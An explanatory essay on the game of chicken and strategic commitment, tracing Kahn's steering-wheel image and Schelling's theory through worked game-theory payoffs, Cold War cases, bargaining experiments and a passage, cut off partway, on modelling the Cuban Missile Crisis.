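# Throwing out the steering wheel: winning a game of chicken by destroying one's own options

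## The game of chicken and the driver without a steering wheel

Chicken is a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash, and both may die. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and they use chicken to model disputes in which each side wants the other to give way and a clash is the worst outcome for both. The game's best-known trick comes from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who described a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window in *On Escalation* (1965). The car can no longer turn, so only the other driver can prevent a crash.

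Kahn's driver first appears drunk and wears dark glasses, so that the opponent has reason to doubt whether the driver can see the road. The driver then throws out the steering wheel. If the opponent is watching, the driver has won. Kahn added that the driver has a problem if the opponent is not watching, or if both drivers try this.

The drunkenness and the glasses make the opponent doubt the driver's judgement. A sober person with a clear view would swerve in time, and this driver might not. But a driver can fake both, and can still turn the car at the last moment. Once the wheel is gone, the driver can't turn the car, whether drunk or sober.

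### From the white line to the nuclear brink

People had been comparing nuclear diplomacy to the game of chicken for some years before Kahn's book. The philosopher Bertrand Russell described the rules in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959). Two very fast cars start towards each other from opposite ends of a long, straight road with a white line down the middle. Each driver has to keep the wheels on one side of the car on the line, so the cars are heading for a collision. If one driver swerves off the line, the other shouts "Chicken!" while passing, and the one who swerved becomes an object of contempt.

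In a slightly earlier version of the game, from the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, teenagers drive stolen cars towards a cliff, and the first to jump out is the chicken. One of them catches a sleeve in the car door and goes over the edge, as the historian Lawrence Freedman recounted in the New Statesman in 2017. Russell's head-on version is the better model of a conflict because each driver's survival depends on what the other does. Kahn's trick also makes sense only in Russell's version. A driver with no steering wheel survives if the oncoming car gets out of the way, but a driver who jams the car door on the way to a cliff will die whatever the other driver does.

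Russell was criticizing "brinkmanship", the word then used for the hard line of John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State. In 1956, Freedman notes, Dulles told an interviewer that getting "to the verge without getting into the war" was a "necessary art", and that a country too scared to go to the brink was lost. Russell objected that the boys who play chicken risk only their own lives, while statesmen also risk the lives of hundreds of millions of others. People call the boys decadent, yet each side in the Cold War admired its own statesmen for their courage and condemned only the other side's. Russell thought the players might get away with it a few times, but sooner or later they would come to dread losing face more than nuclear annihilation, and then neither would swerve.

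### What Kahn used the driver for

Kahn had trained as a physicist and mathematician, and had left the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy, to set up the Hudson Institute. *On Escalation* is about how crises between nuclear powers grow. In extracts from the book compiled by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls escalation a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win by increasing its effort if the other side did not respond by doing the same. Each side holds back mostly because it fears that response, and much less because of the drawbacks of the step itself. The two drivers are in the same situation, since going straight is an excellent move as long as only one of them does it.

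The book arranges the possible steps on a ladder of 44 rungs, from ordinary cold-war friction up to what Kahn called "spasm or insensate war". Kahn did not think that a country on the lowest rung had to climb to the top, or that a country could simply refuse to play. He wrote that a side that desperately wants a settlement without any risk of harm "is likely to get a very bad bargain", a line The New York Review of Books quoted in July 1965.

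The driver without a wheel is an example of what Kahn called the "rationality of irrationality", bargaining tactics in which a party gains a rational advantage from irrational conduct or from the other side's expectation of it. Throwing away the steering wheel of a moving car would normally be mad, but in chicken it can be the winning move if the opponent is paying attention. A driver who pretends to be drunk relies only on the opponent's expectation of irrational conduct.

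The best-known attempt by a government to use the second kind of tactic was President Richard Nixon's "madman theory." In 1969, Freedman writes, Nixon told an aide that the US would let North Vietnam hear that he was obsessed with communism, could not be restrained when angry, and had a hand on the nuclear button. The US then seems to have quietly raised its nuclear alert status so that the Soviet Union and North Vietnam would notice but Americans would not. There is no evidence that this did much to change North Vietnam's calculations. Freedman argues that people stop believing in madness that a leader can switch on and off, and that it is dangerous for a leader to be unable to switch it off.

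Kahn was uneasy about the game too. In a passage that the same review quoted, Kahn wrote that the probability of war resulting from chicken "being played once too often may be very high". Russell's forecast was similar, but the two differed on the cause. Russell thought that the shame of backing down would grow until it outweighed the fear of death. Kahn worried that after a few successes, a hypothetical war might look less real to governments than the gains and prestige in front of them. They might learn only after peace had failed that two sides cannot both stand firm on incompatible positions. In the book, Kahn explained how to win at chicken but advised against relying on it, and called even slow escalation, one rung at a time, a dangerous strategy.

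### Schelling's theory of commitment

Kahn supplied the image, but the economist Thomas Schelling had already developed the theory behind it. The theory's central claim, as Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

According to Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, the essay grew out of Schelling's years of work on the Marshall Plan and other American foreign aid, rather than out of concern with nuclear weapons. In that work, the other negotiators were mostly allies. Economists already knew that when one buyer faces one seller, theory alone does not determine the price. Any price within some range is better for both of them than no sale. Either would accept a worse price within that range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so Schelling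 wrote that "there is no resting place". Yet people do strike such bargains, and Schelling looked for the explanation in their tactics.

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I will not go above $16,000" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000, then a price of $17,000 would cost the buyer $22,000 in all. The buyer would now walk away from that price, and once the seller has seen the bet, the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

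The bet is a *commitment*: an act that removes one's later choices, or makes them not worth taking, before the other party decides. The bet makes a higher price too costly, while throwing out a steering wheel removes the choice altogether, as does burning the bridges behind one's own army. A commitment is *credible* when the other party believes it because going back is impossible or would leave the committed party worse off. A driver who shouts "I won't swerve" has not made a credible commitment, because both drivers know that swerving will still be better than dying when the cars are close.

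Schelling's essay contains a version of Kahn's driver, nine years before *On Escalation*. If one driver speeds up so much that he can't stop, and the other realises this, the other has to yield. The essay also has a forerunner of the drunkenness, in a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling observed that he is more likely to get it "if his eyes are bloodshot". Kahn's two warnings were also in the essay in general form. Schelling called commitment a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it, and he discussed what happens when both sides commit at once. Kahn's contribution was to combine these ideas in a single scene, set in a game that everyone knew.

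Schelling spent the summer of 1957 at RAND and from then on, Fontaine writes, increasingly applied the idea to military conflict. His 1956 essay reappeared in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Kahn's *On Escalation* followed in 1965, and in 1966 Schelling's *Arms and Influence* discussed chicken by name and devoted a long chapter to the art of commitment. The two men moved in the same circle. Fontaine reproduces a photograph from about 1960 of both men among RAND analysts, and Schelling wrote an introduction to a later edition of *On Escalation* (2017).

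Neither of them invented the more general trick of seeming dangerous. History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* traces threats of wildly excessive force back to a Hittite king of the second millennium BCE, who threatened to destroy a hostage-taker and the hostage-taker's land. Schelling and other strategists at Harvard and RAND analysed such behaviour in the late 1950s, but the article finds no evidence that any of them recommended it at the time.

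### The game in numbers

We can see why tactics like these can work in chicken by giving each outcome a number, or *payoff*, for how good it is for a driver. Winning is worth +1, a tie (both swerve) 0, losing −1 and a crash −10. Each cell of the table lists driver A's payoff first and driver B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

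The exact numbers are arbitrary, as long as winning is better than a tie, a tie is better than losing, and losing is better than a crash. Russell's prediction amounts to a change in that order. If statesmen come to find losing face worse than a crash, each does better by going straight whatever the other does, and they collide.

The table treats the drivers as choosing once and at the same moment, so neither sees the other's choice first. A *Nash equilibrium* of such a game is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The two cells in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves are equilibria. If A goes straight and B swerves, A has the best possible result, and B would turn a −1 into a −10 by going straight as well. The same holds with the drivers exchanged. The other two cells are not equilibria. When both swerve, either driver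 could have got +1 by going straight, and when both go straight, either could have got −1 instead of −10 by swerving.

There is a third equilibrium, in which the drivers choose at random. In a *mixed equilibrium* like this one, players choose their moves with fixed probabilities, and for that to be stable, each driver has to be indifferent between the two moves. Suppose B goes straight with probability *p*. Then A can expect:

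- from swerving: 0 × (1 − *p*) + (−1) × *p* = −*p*
- from going straight: 1 × (1 − *p*) + (−10) × *p* = 1 − 11*p*

The two are equal when −*p* = 1 − 11*p*, which gives *p* = 1/10. By symmetry, A must also go straight one time in ten. On average, both drivers then swerve in 81 games out of 100, exactly one swerves in 18, and they crash in 1. Each driver's expected payoff is −*p*, or −0.1 per game. Both would do better if they always swerved, since each would get 0, but each would then be tempted to go straight.

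If two sides play repeatedly and each game has a one in a hundred chance of ending in a crash, the chance of at least one crash passes one half at the 69th game. They can play "once too often," in Kahn's phrase, without either side growing more reckless or making an error of judgement.

A does better to swerve if A thinks the probability that B will go straight is above 1/10. The drunken driver, B, therefore only has to raise a modest doubt about being sober, without convincing A that B is certain to go straight. A worse crash lowers the threshold, which falls to 1 in 1,000 if the crash is scored at −1,000. A can use the same tactic against B.

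Schelling asks what happens when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for only one of them, and the three equilibria do not answer that question. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers follow the same strategy and occasionally crash. The other two equilibria avoid the crash, but one is better for A and the other is better for B by the same amount. Even if both drivers know the table, and know that the other knows it, they cannot work out from it which of them should swerve.

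## How removing an option makes the other driver swerve

The two truck drivers are stuck because, in the table, they choose at the same moment. Suppose instead that A first either keeps the steering wheel or throws it out of the window, and B sees what A does. Both drivers then choose whether to swerve, unless A has thrown out the wheel, in which case only B can choose. Game theorists solve a game like this backwards from the last stage, because the best first move depends on what it will lead to.

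If A throws out the wheel, A's car will go straight. B then gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets +1. If A keeps the wheel, they play the ordinary game, whose three equilibria are worth +1, −1 and −0.1 to A. A therefore throws out the wheel at the first stage, because this guarantees +1, while keeping it is worth that much only in the equilibrium where A goes straight and B swerves.

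Saying "I will go straight" doesn't change the payoffs, so it isn't a credible commitment. B might believe A and swerve, but B could also make the same announcement, and the payoffs are no basis for believing one announcement over the other. All three equilibria therefore remain, whereas throwing out A's steering wheel leaves only the one in which B swerves.

Schelling treated a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut in some of one's own payoffs. A could therefore keep the wheel and make a bet, like the house buyer's, that penalises A for swerving. If B goes straight, A gets −1 from swerving and −10 from crashing, so the penalty must be more than 9 for A to prefer the crash. With a penalty of 5, A would get −6 from swerving and would still swerve at the last moment.

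A gains by losing the option to swerve because B goes straight in response to that option. Someone alone can simply leave an unwanted option unused. A driver heading for a fallen tree, for example, gains nothing by throwing out the wheel, because the tree won't move. Schelling found the same effect as in chicken in the secret ballot. Voters who cannot prove how they voted cannot sell their votes, and nobody gains by threatening them. Even cases that seem to involve one person have a second decision-maker of a kind, as when a smoker who doesn't trust a later self goes on holiday in the wilds without cigarettes.

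Game theory in the 1950s could not handle this well. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John von Neumann had argued that any game with several stages reduces to a single table in which the players choose complete plans at the same time. That reduction tends to hide who knows what, and when. Schelling's examples depended on those details, and Myerson credits the examples with prompting John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten to develop the theory that now handles them.

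### What has to hold

The derivation fails if A has a spare steering wheel under the seat. If B knows about the spare, B should expect A to fit it in time, and the drivers are back in the ordinary game. If B doesn't know, A does even better than before, because B swerves and A can still steer. But if B has considered that A might have a hidden spare, B will be suspicious whenever A throws a wheel out of the window.

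The house buyer's bet has a similar weakness, as Schelling pointed out. The seller can find the person who took the bet, offer a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. That person would collect nothing if the house sold for $16,000, so they should accept. Betting with many people would help the buyer, because the seller would have to track them all down.

A smart contract is a modern device that is harder to cancel. It is a program on a blockchain that its creator no longer controls after releasing it. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which one player has a coin and a second player can set off a nuclear annihilation. The first player can safely keep the coin, because the second would not carry out the threat. But if the second player can first release a program that retaliates automatically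 unless the coin arrives, the first player hands over the coin. On most blockchains anyone can read the program, so the first player can see the commitment.

A loophole in a commitment leaves a way to back down, as a spare steering wheel would. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling contrasts two Western commitments in Berlin. The Western powers occupied West Berlin and could not have given up any of it gracefully. Their commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, and when the Berlin Wall went up, they interpreted that commitment as not requiring them to use force. Schelling thought that the Wall might not have gone up if they had been obliged to knock it down.

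B also has to see the wheel thrown out and understand what it means. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy humanity if anyone attacks. Kubrick took advice from Schelling on the script (Reiter 2025, *Introduction*), and the title character praises the machine's "automated and irrevocable decision-making process". No one can switch the machine off, so it meets the requirement of irreversibility. But it does not deter the American general who sends his bombers, because the Soviet leaders were waiting until the following Monday to announce it.

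Real governments have failed to communicate a warning even when they tried. In 1950, according to *The Art of Commitment*, China seriously tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American troops occupy all of North Korea. The Americans missed the message, misunderstood it or didn't believe it. They advanced towards the Chinese border with their forces dangerously exposed, the one thing Schelling was sure they would not have done if they had understood.

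Timing also matters, because B needs long enough to notice and turn. Schelling discussed a case where striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks. If a train can stop faster than the strikers can get up, the driver has to stop. Schelling suggested that the driver could set the train to a slow speed, climb down in full view, and walk through the station to rejoin it on the other side. While the driver is off the train, only the strikers can prevent a disaster. They could defeat this tactic by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they let the driver know before he climbs down, because after that nobody could stop the train.

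Finally, B must prefer losing to crashing. Schelling noted that other motorists give taxi drivers plenty of room because they know taxi drivers don't mind a few dents. Throwing out the steering wheel is a bad idea against a driver like that, or against one who is too angry to give way or has nowhere to go. Schelling warned that an enemy without a tolerable way out may react "like a trapped lion". If B would rather crash than lose, A gets −10 by committing instead of the −1 A would have got by swerving.

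Throwing out the wheel influences B only if B knows about it, so B can counter the tactic by refusing to look. If A sees B put on a blindfold first, A has no reason to throw out the wheel, since doing so would give up the ability to swerve without influencing B. Schelling observed that motorists do something similar when they avoid the eye of a police officer directing traffic. The officer has to ticket a driver who saw the signal and ignored it, but may excuse one who didn't look as merely stupid. Schelling likewise advised soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact, so that the rioters can tell their threats aren't getting through. These tactics have to come before the other side commits, because once A has thrown out the wheel, a blindfold only makes B more likely to die.

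### When the other driver might not see

In fog, A can't be sure that B will see the wheel go. Suppose that B sees it with probability *v* and then swerves, and that B goes straight half the time after seeing nothing. A can expect:

- from throwing out the wheel: *v* × 1 + (1 − *v*) × (½ × 1 + ½ × (−10)) = 5.5*v* − 4.5
- from keeping it and swerving: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5

Keeping the wheel and going straight gives A −4.5, which is worse than swerving. Throwing the wheel out is better than swerving only if 5.5*v* is greater than 4, so *v*, the chance that B sees the wheel go, has to be above 8/11, or about 73%. If B has only an even chance of seeing it, A can expect −1.75 from throwing the wheel out, which is much worse than swerving.

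The threshold depends on what B does if B doesn't see A throw out the wheel. It falls to 5/11 if B then goes straight only one time in five, and rises to 9/11 if B always goes straight. It depends even more on how bad the crash is. If we score the crash at −1,000 and B still goes straight half the time when the wheel goes unnoticed, A needs a probability above 99.7% that B sees it go. A worse crash gives B a stronger reason to swerve after seeing the wheel go, but it also makes A's gamble far more dangerous.

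This calculation takes B's habits as given. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage when the second mover also reasons about what the first mover is likely to have done. Suppose one firm would build a large factory to make its rival build a small one, but would prefer a medium factory if the rival were going to build a small one anyway. The rival learns about the factory from slightly unreliable reports. If the rival is sure the factory is large, it will dismiss a report of a medium one as a mistake and still build a small one. The first firm will therefore build a medium factory, which means the rival was wrong to be sure.

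Chicken is less vulnerable to noise, because A wants to go straight anyway if B is going to swerve. A can therefore still win, but the noise also makes it possible again for B to win. Suppose B sometimes imagines seeing wheels fly out of windows, and is sure that A will keep the wheel and swerve. B will then dismiss even a real flying wheel as a false alarm and go straight. A expects this, so A keeps the wheel and swerves. This can't happen if B's only possible mistake is to miss a wheel, since any wheel B sees must then be real. In that case, A would throw the wheel out whenever *v* was above 9/11.

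Bagwell's result also assumes that nobody randomises. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium too, which is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. If the first mover occasionally does something else, the second mover can't dismiss a surprising report as noise, so reports still affect the second mover's choice. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had people play a similar game with signals of varying quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted, and the results gave some support to van Damme and Hurkens.

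Commitment can also lose its value when the second mover has to pay to see what the first mover has done. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games even a small cost of looking makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the second mover couldn't see at all, because a player who is sure what the first mover has done won't pay to check. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in a contest where the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal. A driver in a game of chicken is watching the other car anyway, but a government may have to pay for spies and satellites to find out what its opponent has done.

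### Burning bridges

Armies used this tactic long before there were cars. *The Art of Commitment* describes an army that faces an advancing enemy and has a bridge behind it. The enemy keeps coming because it expects the army to run, so the bridge mainly helps the enemy, just as A's steering wheel mainly helps the other driver. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy can no longer count on a retreat and has to decide whether to attack soldiers who can only stand and fight.

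Schelling connected this to a legal doctrine called the "last clear chance". Before an accident, there is often a period when one party can still prevent it and the other can't. The law holds the party with the last clear chance responsible for the collision. In strategy, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this chance to its opponent. A does this by throwing out the wheel, after which only B can prevent the crash.

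The Greek commander Xenophon used the principle both when defending and when attacking, because he wanted the enemy to be the side that could retreat. Expecting an attack, he placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine and remarked that he would like the enemy to think it easy to retreat in every direction. When he had to take a hill, he left the defenders a way to escape.

*The Art of Commitment* also gives a modern example. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland that the Nationalists still held after losing the civil war. This in effect threw out the steering wheel, because evacuating the troops under fire would have been extremely difficult. If attacked, they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Washington had not planned this commitment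 and found it embarrassing.

Burning a bridge differs from throwing out a steering wheel in two ways. First, it can change how one's own soldiers fight. Schelling quotes Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded army an outlet and not to press "a desperate foe too hard". If desperate soldiers fight harder, a general may gain by burning the bridge even if the enemy never finds out, whereas A gains from throwing out the wheel only if B sees it. Second, a much stronger enemy may be happy to attack an army that can't get away, because it can win the battle, while neither driver can win a head-on collision.

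### Do states throw out the wheel?

Schelling thought governments routinely relied on this kind of commitment. The US Department of Defense wanted as many options as possible for responding to an enemy. Schelling agreed up to a point, but replied in *The Art of Commitment* that some options "are an embarrassment", and that American deterrence abroad depended on "surrendering and destroying options". A leading example was the garrison in West Berlin, whose American troops numbered only 7,000 and could not have defeated the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and their deaths would have made it impossible for the United States to stay out. Strategists call a force like this a tripwire.

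The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that states almost never tie their hands in this way. They would rather keep the ability to stay out of the wrong war, even if their threats become less believable. The book examines five methods, mostly in the period since 1945:

| Method | What Reiter found |
|---|---|
| Brinkmanship, creating a risk that a crisis will get out of control | Crises almost never led to war by accident, and states did not create such risks on purpose |
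| Alliance treaties and public pledges | Every alliance treaty had wording that let its members stay out of a war |
| Tripwire troops | Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe to tie their hands |
| Mad leaders | Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all feigned madness, without success |
| Automatic retaliation | No state has given a computer the power to start a war |

The last row includes the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand". According to the chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, it did not have the power of a doomsday machine, although many people have described it as a real one. The chapter *Brinkmanship* covers the crises over Berlin, the Taiwan Straits and Cuba, and concludes that the leaders wanted to control the risk of escalation and were able to. Reiter sees the same restraint in the recent conflict between Iran, Israel and the United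 States, in which Iran fired at an American base it knew had missile defences and held back from more dangerous attacks on American warships.

One exception is President Johnson, who believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, though Reiter considers this untypical of the Cold War. When states want to make a threat more believable, Reiter finds, they usually prefer to spend money or effort on it in advance, which shows that they care but leaves them a way out. In a favourable review of the book, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch adds that theorists should worry if they can't find clear cases of leaders suffering politically for breaking a commitment to fight.

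None of this refutes the derivation for A and B. Reiter thinks states avoid some of these methods because the methods would work, and would drag a state into a war it didn't want. Schelling's logic can be right even if he exaggerated how often governments act on it. Schelling himself had observed that there is "no simple, universal way for persons or nations to assume commitments".

Reiter's case is strongest on doomsday machines and mad leaders, and weaker on tripwires. The Berlin garrison's effect depended on what Soviet leaders thought would happen if they attacked it, whatever American presidents had intended. Those intentions are also open to dispute. According to *The Art of Commitment*, when the US administration asked Congress for permission to station divisions in Europe, it explicitly argued that they would leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that America would be "automatically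 involved" in a war there.

Evidence of successful deterrence is also hard to find, because when it works, nothing happens. Reiter anticipates a version of this objection, that brinkmanship might work so well that the other side gives in before a crisis can get out of hand, and searched two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states for examples. The search found only a partial one, the Cuban Missile Crisis. But if the Berlin garrison persuaded Soviet leaders never to attack, there may be no episode to put in a data set.

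States can also tie their hands partly. In the table, B does better by swerving if there is more than a one in ten chance that A will go straight, so A doesn't have to make swerving impossible. Similarly, a treaty with an escape clause may still make it somewhat harder to abandon an ally, which may be enough. Reiter accepts that states occasionally do this, and finds that they tie their hands no more than they think they must.

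Their caution makes sense given the visibility calculation. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000, a driver who throws out the wheel has to be more than 99.7% sure that the other driver will see it. After the failure of China's warnings in 1950, it is hard to see how a government could be that sure of its opponent.

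## What happens when both drivers commit

Kahn warned that a driver who throws out the steering wheel has a problem if the other driver does the same. To see how big the problem is, suppose that A and B decide at the same moment whether to throw out their wheels. If only one of them does it, the other notices in time and swerves. If both do it, they crash. If both keep their wheels, they play the ordinary game, and we assume that they use its mixed equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

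| | B keeps the wheel | B throws it out |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the wheel** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **A throws it out** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is another game of chicken, with throwing out the wheel in place of going straight. It has two equilibria in which one driver throws out the wheel and the other keeps it, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which driver does which, so the drivers still have to settle who gives way, only at an earlier stage.

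There is also a mixed equilibrium. If B throws out the wheel with probability *q*, A can expect:

- from keeping: −0.1 × (1 − *q*) + (−1) × *q* = −0.1 − 0.9*q*
- from throwing: 1 × (1 − *q*) + (−10) × *q* = 1 − 11*q*

The two are equal when *q* = 1.1/10.1, or about 0.109. Both drivers then throw out their wheels and crash in 1.2% of games. Both keep their wheels in 79.4% of games, and one in a hundred of those ends in an ordinary crash, which adds 0.8%. The total risk of a crash is about 2%, twice what it was when the wheels were fixed, and each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. A removable wheel helps a driver who has the only one, but when both drivers have one, both would be better off if neither wheel could be removed.

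Further chances to commit make things worse. If drivers who have both kept their wheels get a second chance to throw them out, the risk of a crash rises to 2.9%. With ten chances it reaches 8%, and it approaches 10% as the number grows. At that limit, each driver's expected payoff is −1, which is no better than giving way at the start.

The risk of a crash roughly doubles however bad the crash would be. With a crash scored at −1,000, it goes from one in a million to about two in a million. The doubling depends on the drivers choosing at the same time and having no way to tell which of them should throw out the wheel. If A threw slightly sooner and B could see it, A would win and nobody would crash.

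### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling thought that theorists should allow for ties without assuming them. If everyone in a foot race runs equally fast and knows it, the race must end in a tie and there is no reason to run. *The Strategy of Conflict* describes a bargaining game in which a player can leave through a one-way turnstile, and the offer they leave behind stands. Whoever gets out first with a favourable offer on the table wins. With two turnstiles, both players may go through at once, each leaving a demand that the other can no longer accept.

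Commitments made at different times can also collide if news travels slowly. In his 1956 essay, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Face to face, the first person to make an offer with these words wins. But suppose a buyer and a seller must bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer on signing. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although both wanted one. A person known to be unreachable by letter has an advantage, because no letter can deter them from signing.

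Governments make such commitments in public. Schelling observed that national representatives often stir up public opinion before a negotiation so that they can't make concessions. The other side may be doing the same, and neither knows exactly how firmly the other is committed. He wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a war could start if both sides misjudged each other's commitments and bound themselves to irreconcilable positions.

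### Two bargainers who both try to commit

In bargaining, the worst outcome is only a failure to reach a deal. The economist Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's idea in 1982. In his model, two people each demand a share of a sum. If the demands add up to more than the total, each privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, and both then decide at the same time whether to do so. When they make their demands, they know only how likely each possible loss is. Each may therefore demand a lot, hoping that backing down would mean a large loss for them and a small one for the other. If both would lose a lot, neither backs down and there is no deal, though neither has made a mistake. The model also has outcomes in which they agree, so it explains how rational people can fail to reach a deal but doesn't predict that they will.

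Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007; final version 2008) reached a stronger conclusion with a model in which each side can pay a small cost to attempt a binding commitment before bargaining. If attempts always succeed, there are three possible outcomes. In two of them one side gets everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts fail even rarely, the only possible outcome is that both sides try to claim everything, and they end in conflict whenever both attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, conflict occurs 81% of the time.

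A small chance that commitments fail can make conflict more likely, because it gives each side a reason to attempt one even when the other is doing the same. Suppose $100 is at stake and B tries to commit to taking all of it. Either side's attempt fails one time in ten, and the two split the money equally if neither is committed. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whether or not A attempts a commitment. If it fails, A gets $50 without an attempt and an average of $95 with one. The attempt therefore raises A's expected gain from $5 to $9.50, so it is worth making if it costs less than $4.50. If B's attempt could not fail, A would have no reason to pay for one.

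This argument holds only if a failed deal is no worse for A than giving in. In chicken, a crash is much worse than giving in, so the model fits negotiations that risk a lost sale better than conflicts that risk nuclear war. If both drivers know that a wheel may stick when they try to throw it out, and each can see whether the other has succeeded, both will always try only if the chance of success is below 1.1/10.1, the same 10.9% as before. If wheels come off one time in twenty, both drivers might as well try, but if they come off nine times in ten, A should leave the wheel alone when B is sure to try.

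People in the laboratory are also less greedy than such models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. In theory, a responder who can commit beforehand to rejecting low offers should be able to take nearly everything. Responders did exploit this power, but less than predicted, and they demanded less than proposers do in the ordinary game. When only the responder can commit, however, there is no risk of two conflicting commitments.

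Two drivers can't outvote each other, but when more than two people bargain, the effect of trying to commit depends on the voting rule. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, found that when everyone has to agree, attempts to commit cause more delay as the group grows. If a proposal can pass with all but one in favor, the delay disappears, because the others can leave out anyone who holds out for too much.

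### A threat that leaves something to chance

If both drivers throw out their wheels, they are certain to crash. Schelling's alternative was a threat that leaves something to chance, in which one side starts a process that may end in disaster and does not fully control whether it will. In one example from *The Strategy of Conflict*, a person in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other person won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip, the other has a reason to row. Schelling stressed that the danger has to be real, because just talking about it convinces nobody.

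In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained the idea with a modified game of chess that has an extra outcome called disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. In the first version, disaster occurs as soon as one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the centre line. Players who can see the board never let this happen. Once one player crosses, the other stays back, because crossing too would be choosing disaster.

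In the second version, the referee rolls a die when the pieces are in that position, and disaster happens only if it lands on one. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again after the next move if neither piece has gone back. Now the second player may cross too, hoping the other will retreat. With the payoffs from chicken, a player who retreats gets −1. Staying for one roll is worth 1/6 × (−10) + 5/6 × 1, or −0.83, if the other player is certain to retreat afterwards, which is only slightly better than retreating. If both stay for four rolls, the chance of disaster is 52%.

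Schelling remarked that chicken nearly disappears without uncertainty, and the first version of the game shows why. If both drivers know exactly who has the last chance to turn, that driver turns, and there is no contest of nerves. Drivers can frighten each other only because neither is sure what the other will do or how late a car can still swerve.

A threat of this kind also does less damage when both sides make it. Suppose each driver can visibly fit a device with an 11% chance of jamming the steering, and nobody finds out whether it has jammed until it is too late. If only A has one, the chance that A will go straight is above 1/10, the point at which swerving becomes better for B, so B swerves and A wins. If both have one, each tries to swerve, and they crash only if both devices jam, which happens 1.2% of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is then about −0.12, compared with −0.2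 when both can throw out their wheels. A device more likely to jam would add to the danger without gaining anything. Schelling reached a similar result for threats that may go off by accident, finding that the best one is barely larger than the smallest that works.

A government can't set the risk of war at a precise figure such as 11%. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the edge, where nobody can tell exactly how great the danger is. Field (2014) observes in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* that Schelling's emphasis on manipulating risk can be read as support for brinkmanship.

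### Thirteen days on the slope

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. If Kennedy simply made a threat and Khrushchev gave in, it is hard to see why Khrushchev sent the missiles, since he could have foreseen that he would lose.

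*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) therefore models the crisis as a slow game of chicken in which both sides run the risk and neither knows how much the other fears a war. On each of the thirteen days from 16 to 28 October, each side either concedes or defies the other. As in the drivers' table, winning is worth +1, losing −1, and a tie 0. A catastrophe takes between 0 and 10 points from each side, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own number. A side whose number is below 1 would rather have the catastrophe than lose, so one side in ten never concedes.

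If neither side concedes, the probability of catastrophe rises each day, and neither side can control it. Dixit and colleagues put it at 1% on the first day. For the middle of the crisis, they used Kennedy's estimate of a 20% chance of war on the day the blockade began. They made the risk rise sharply on the last Friday and Saturday and set it at 100% on the Sunday, when American invasion plans would have taken effect.

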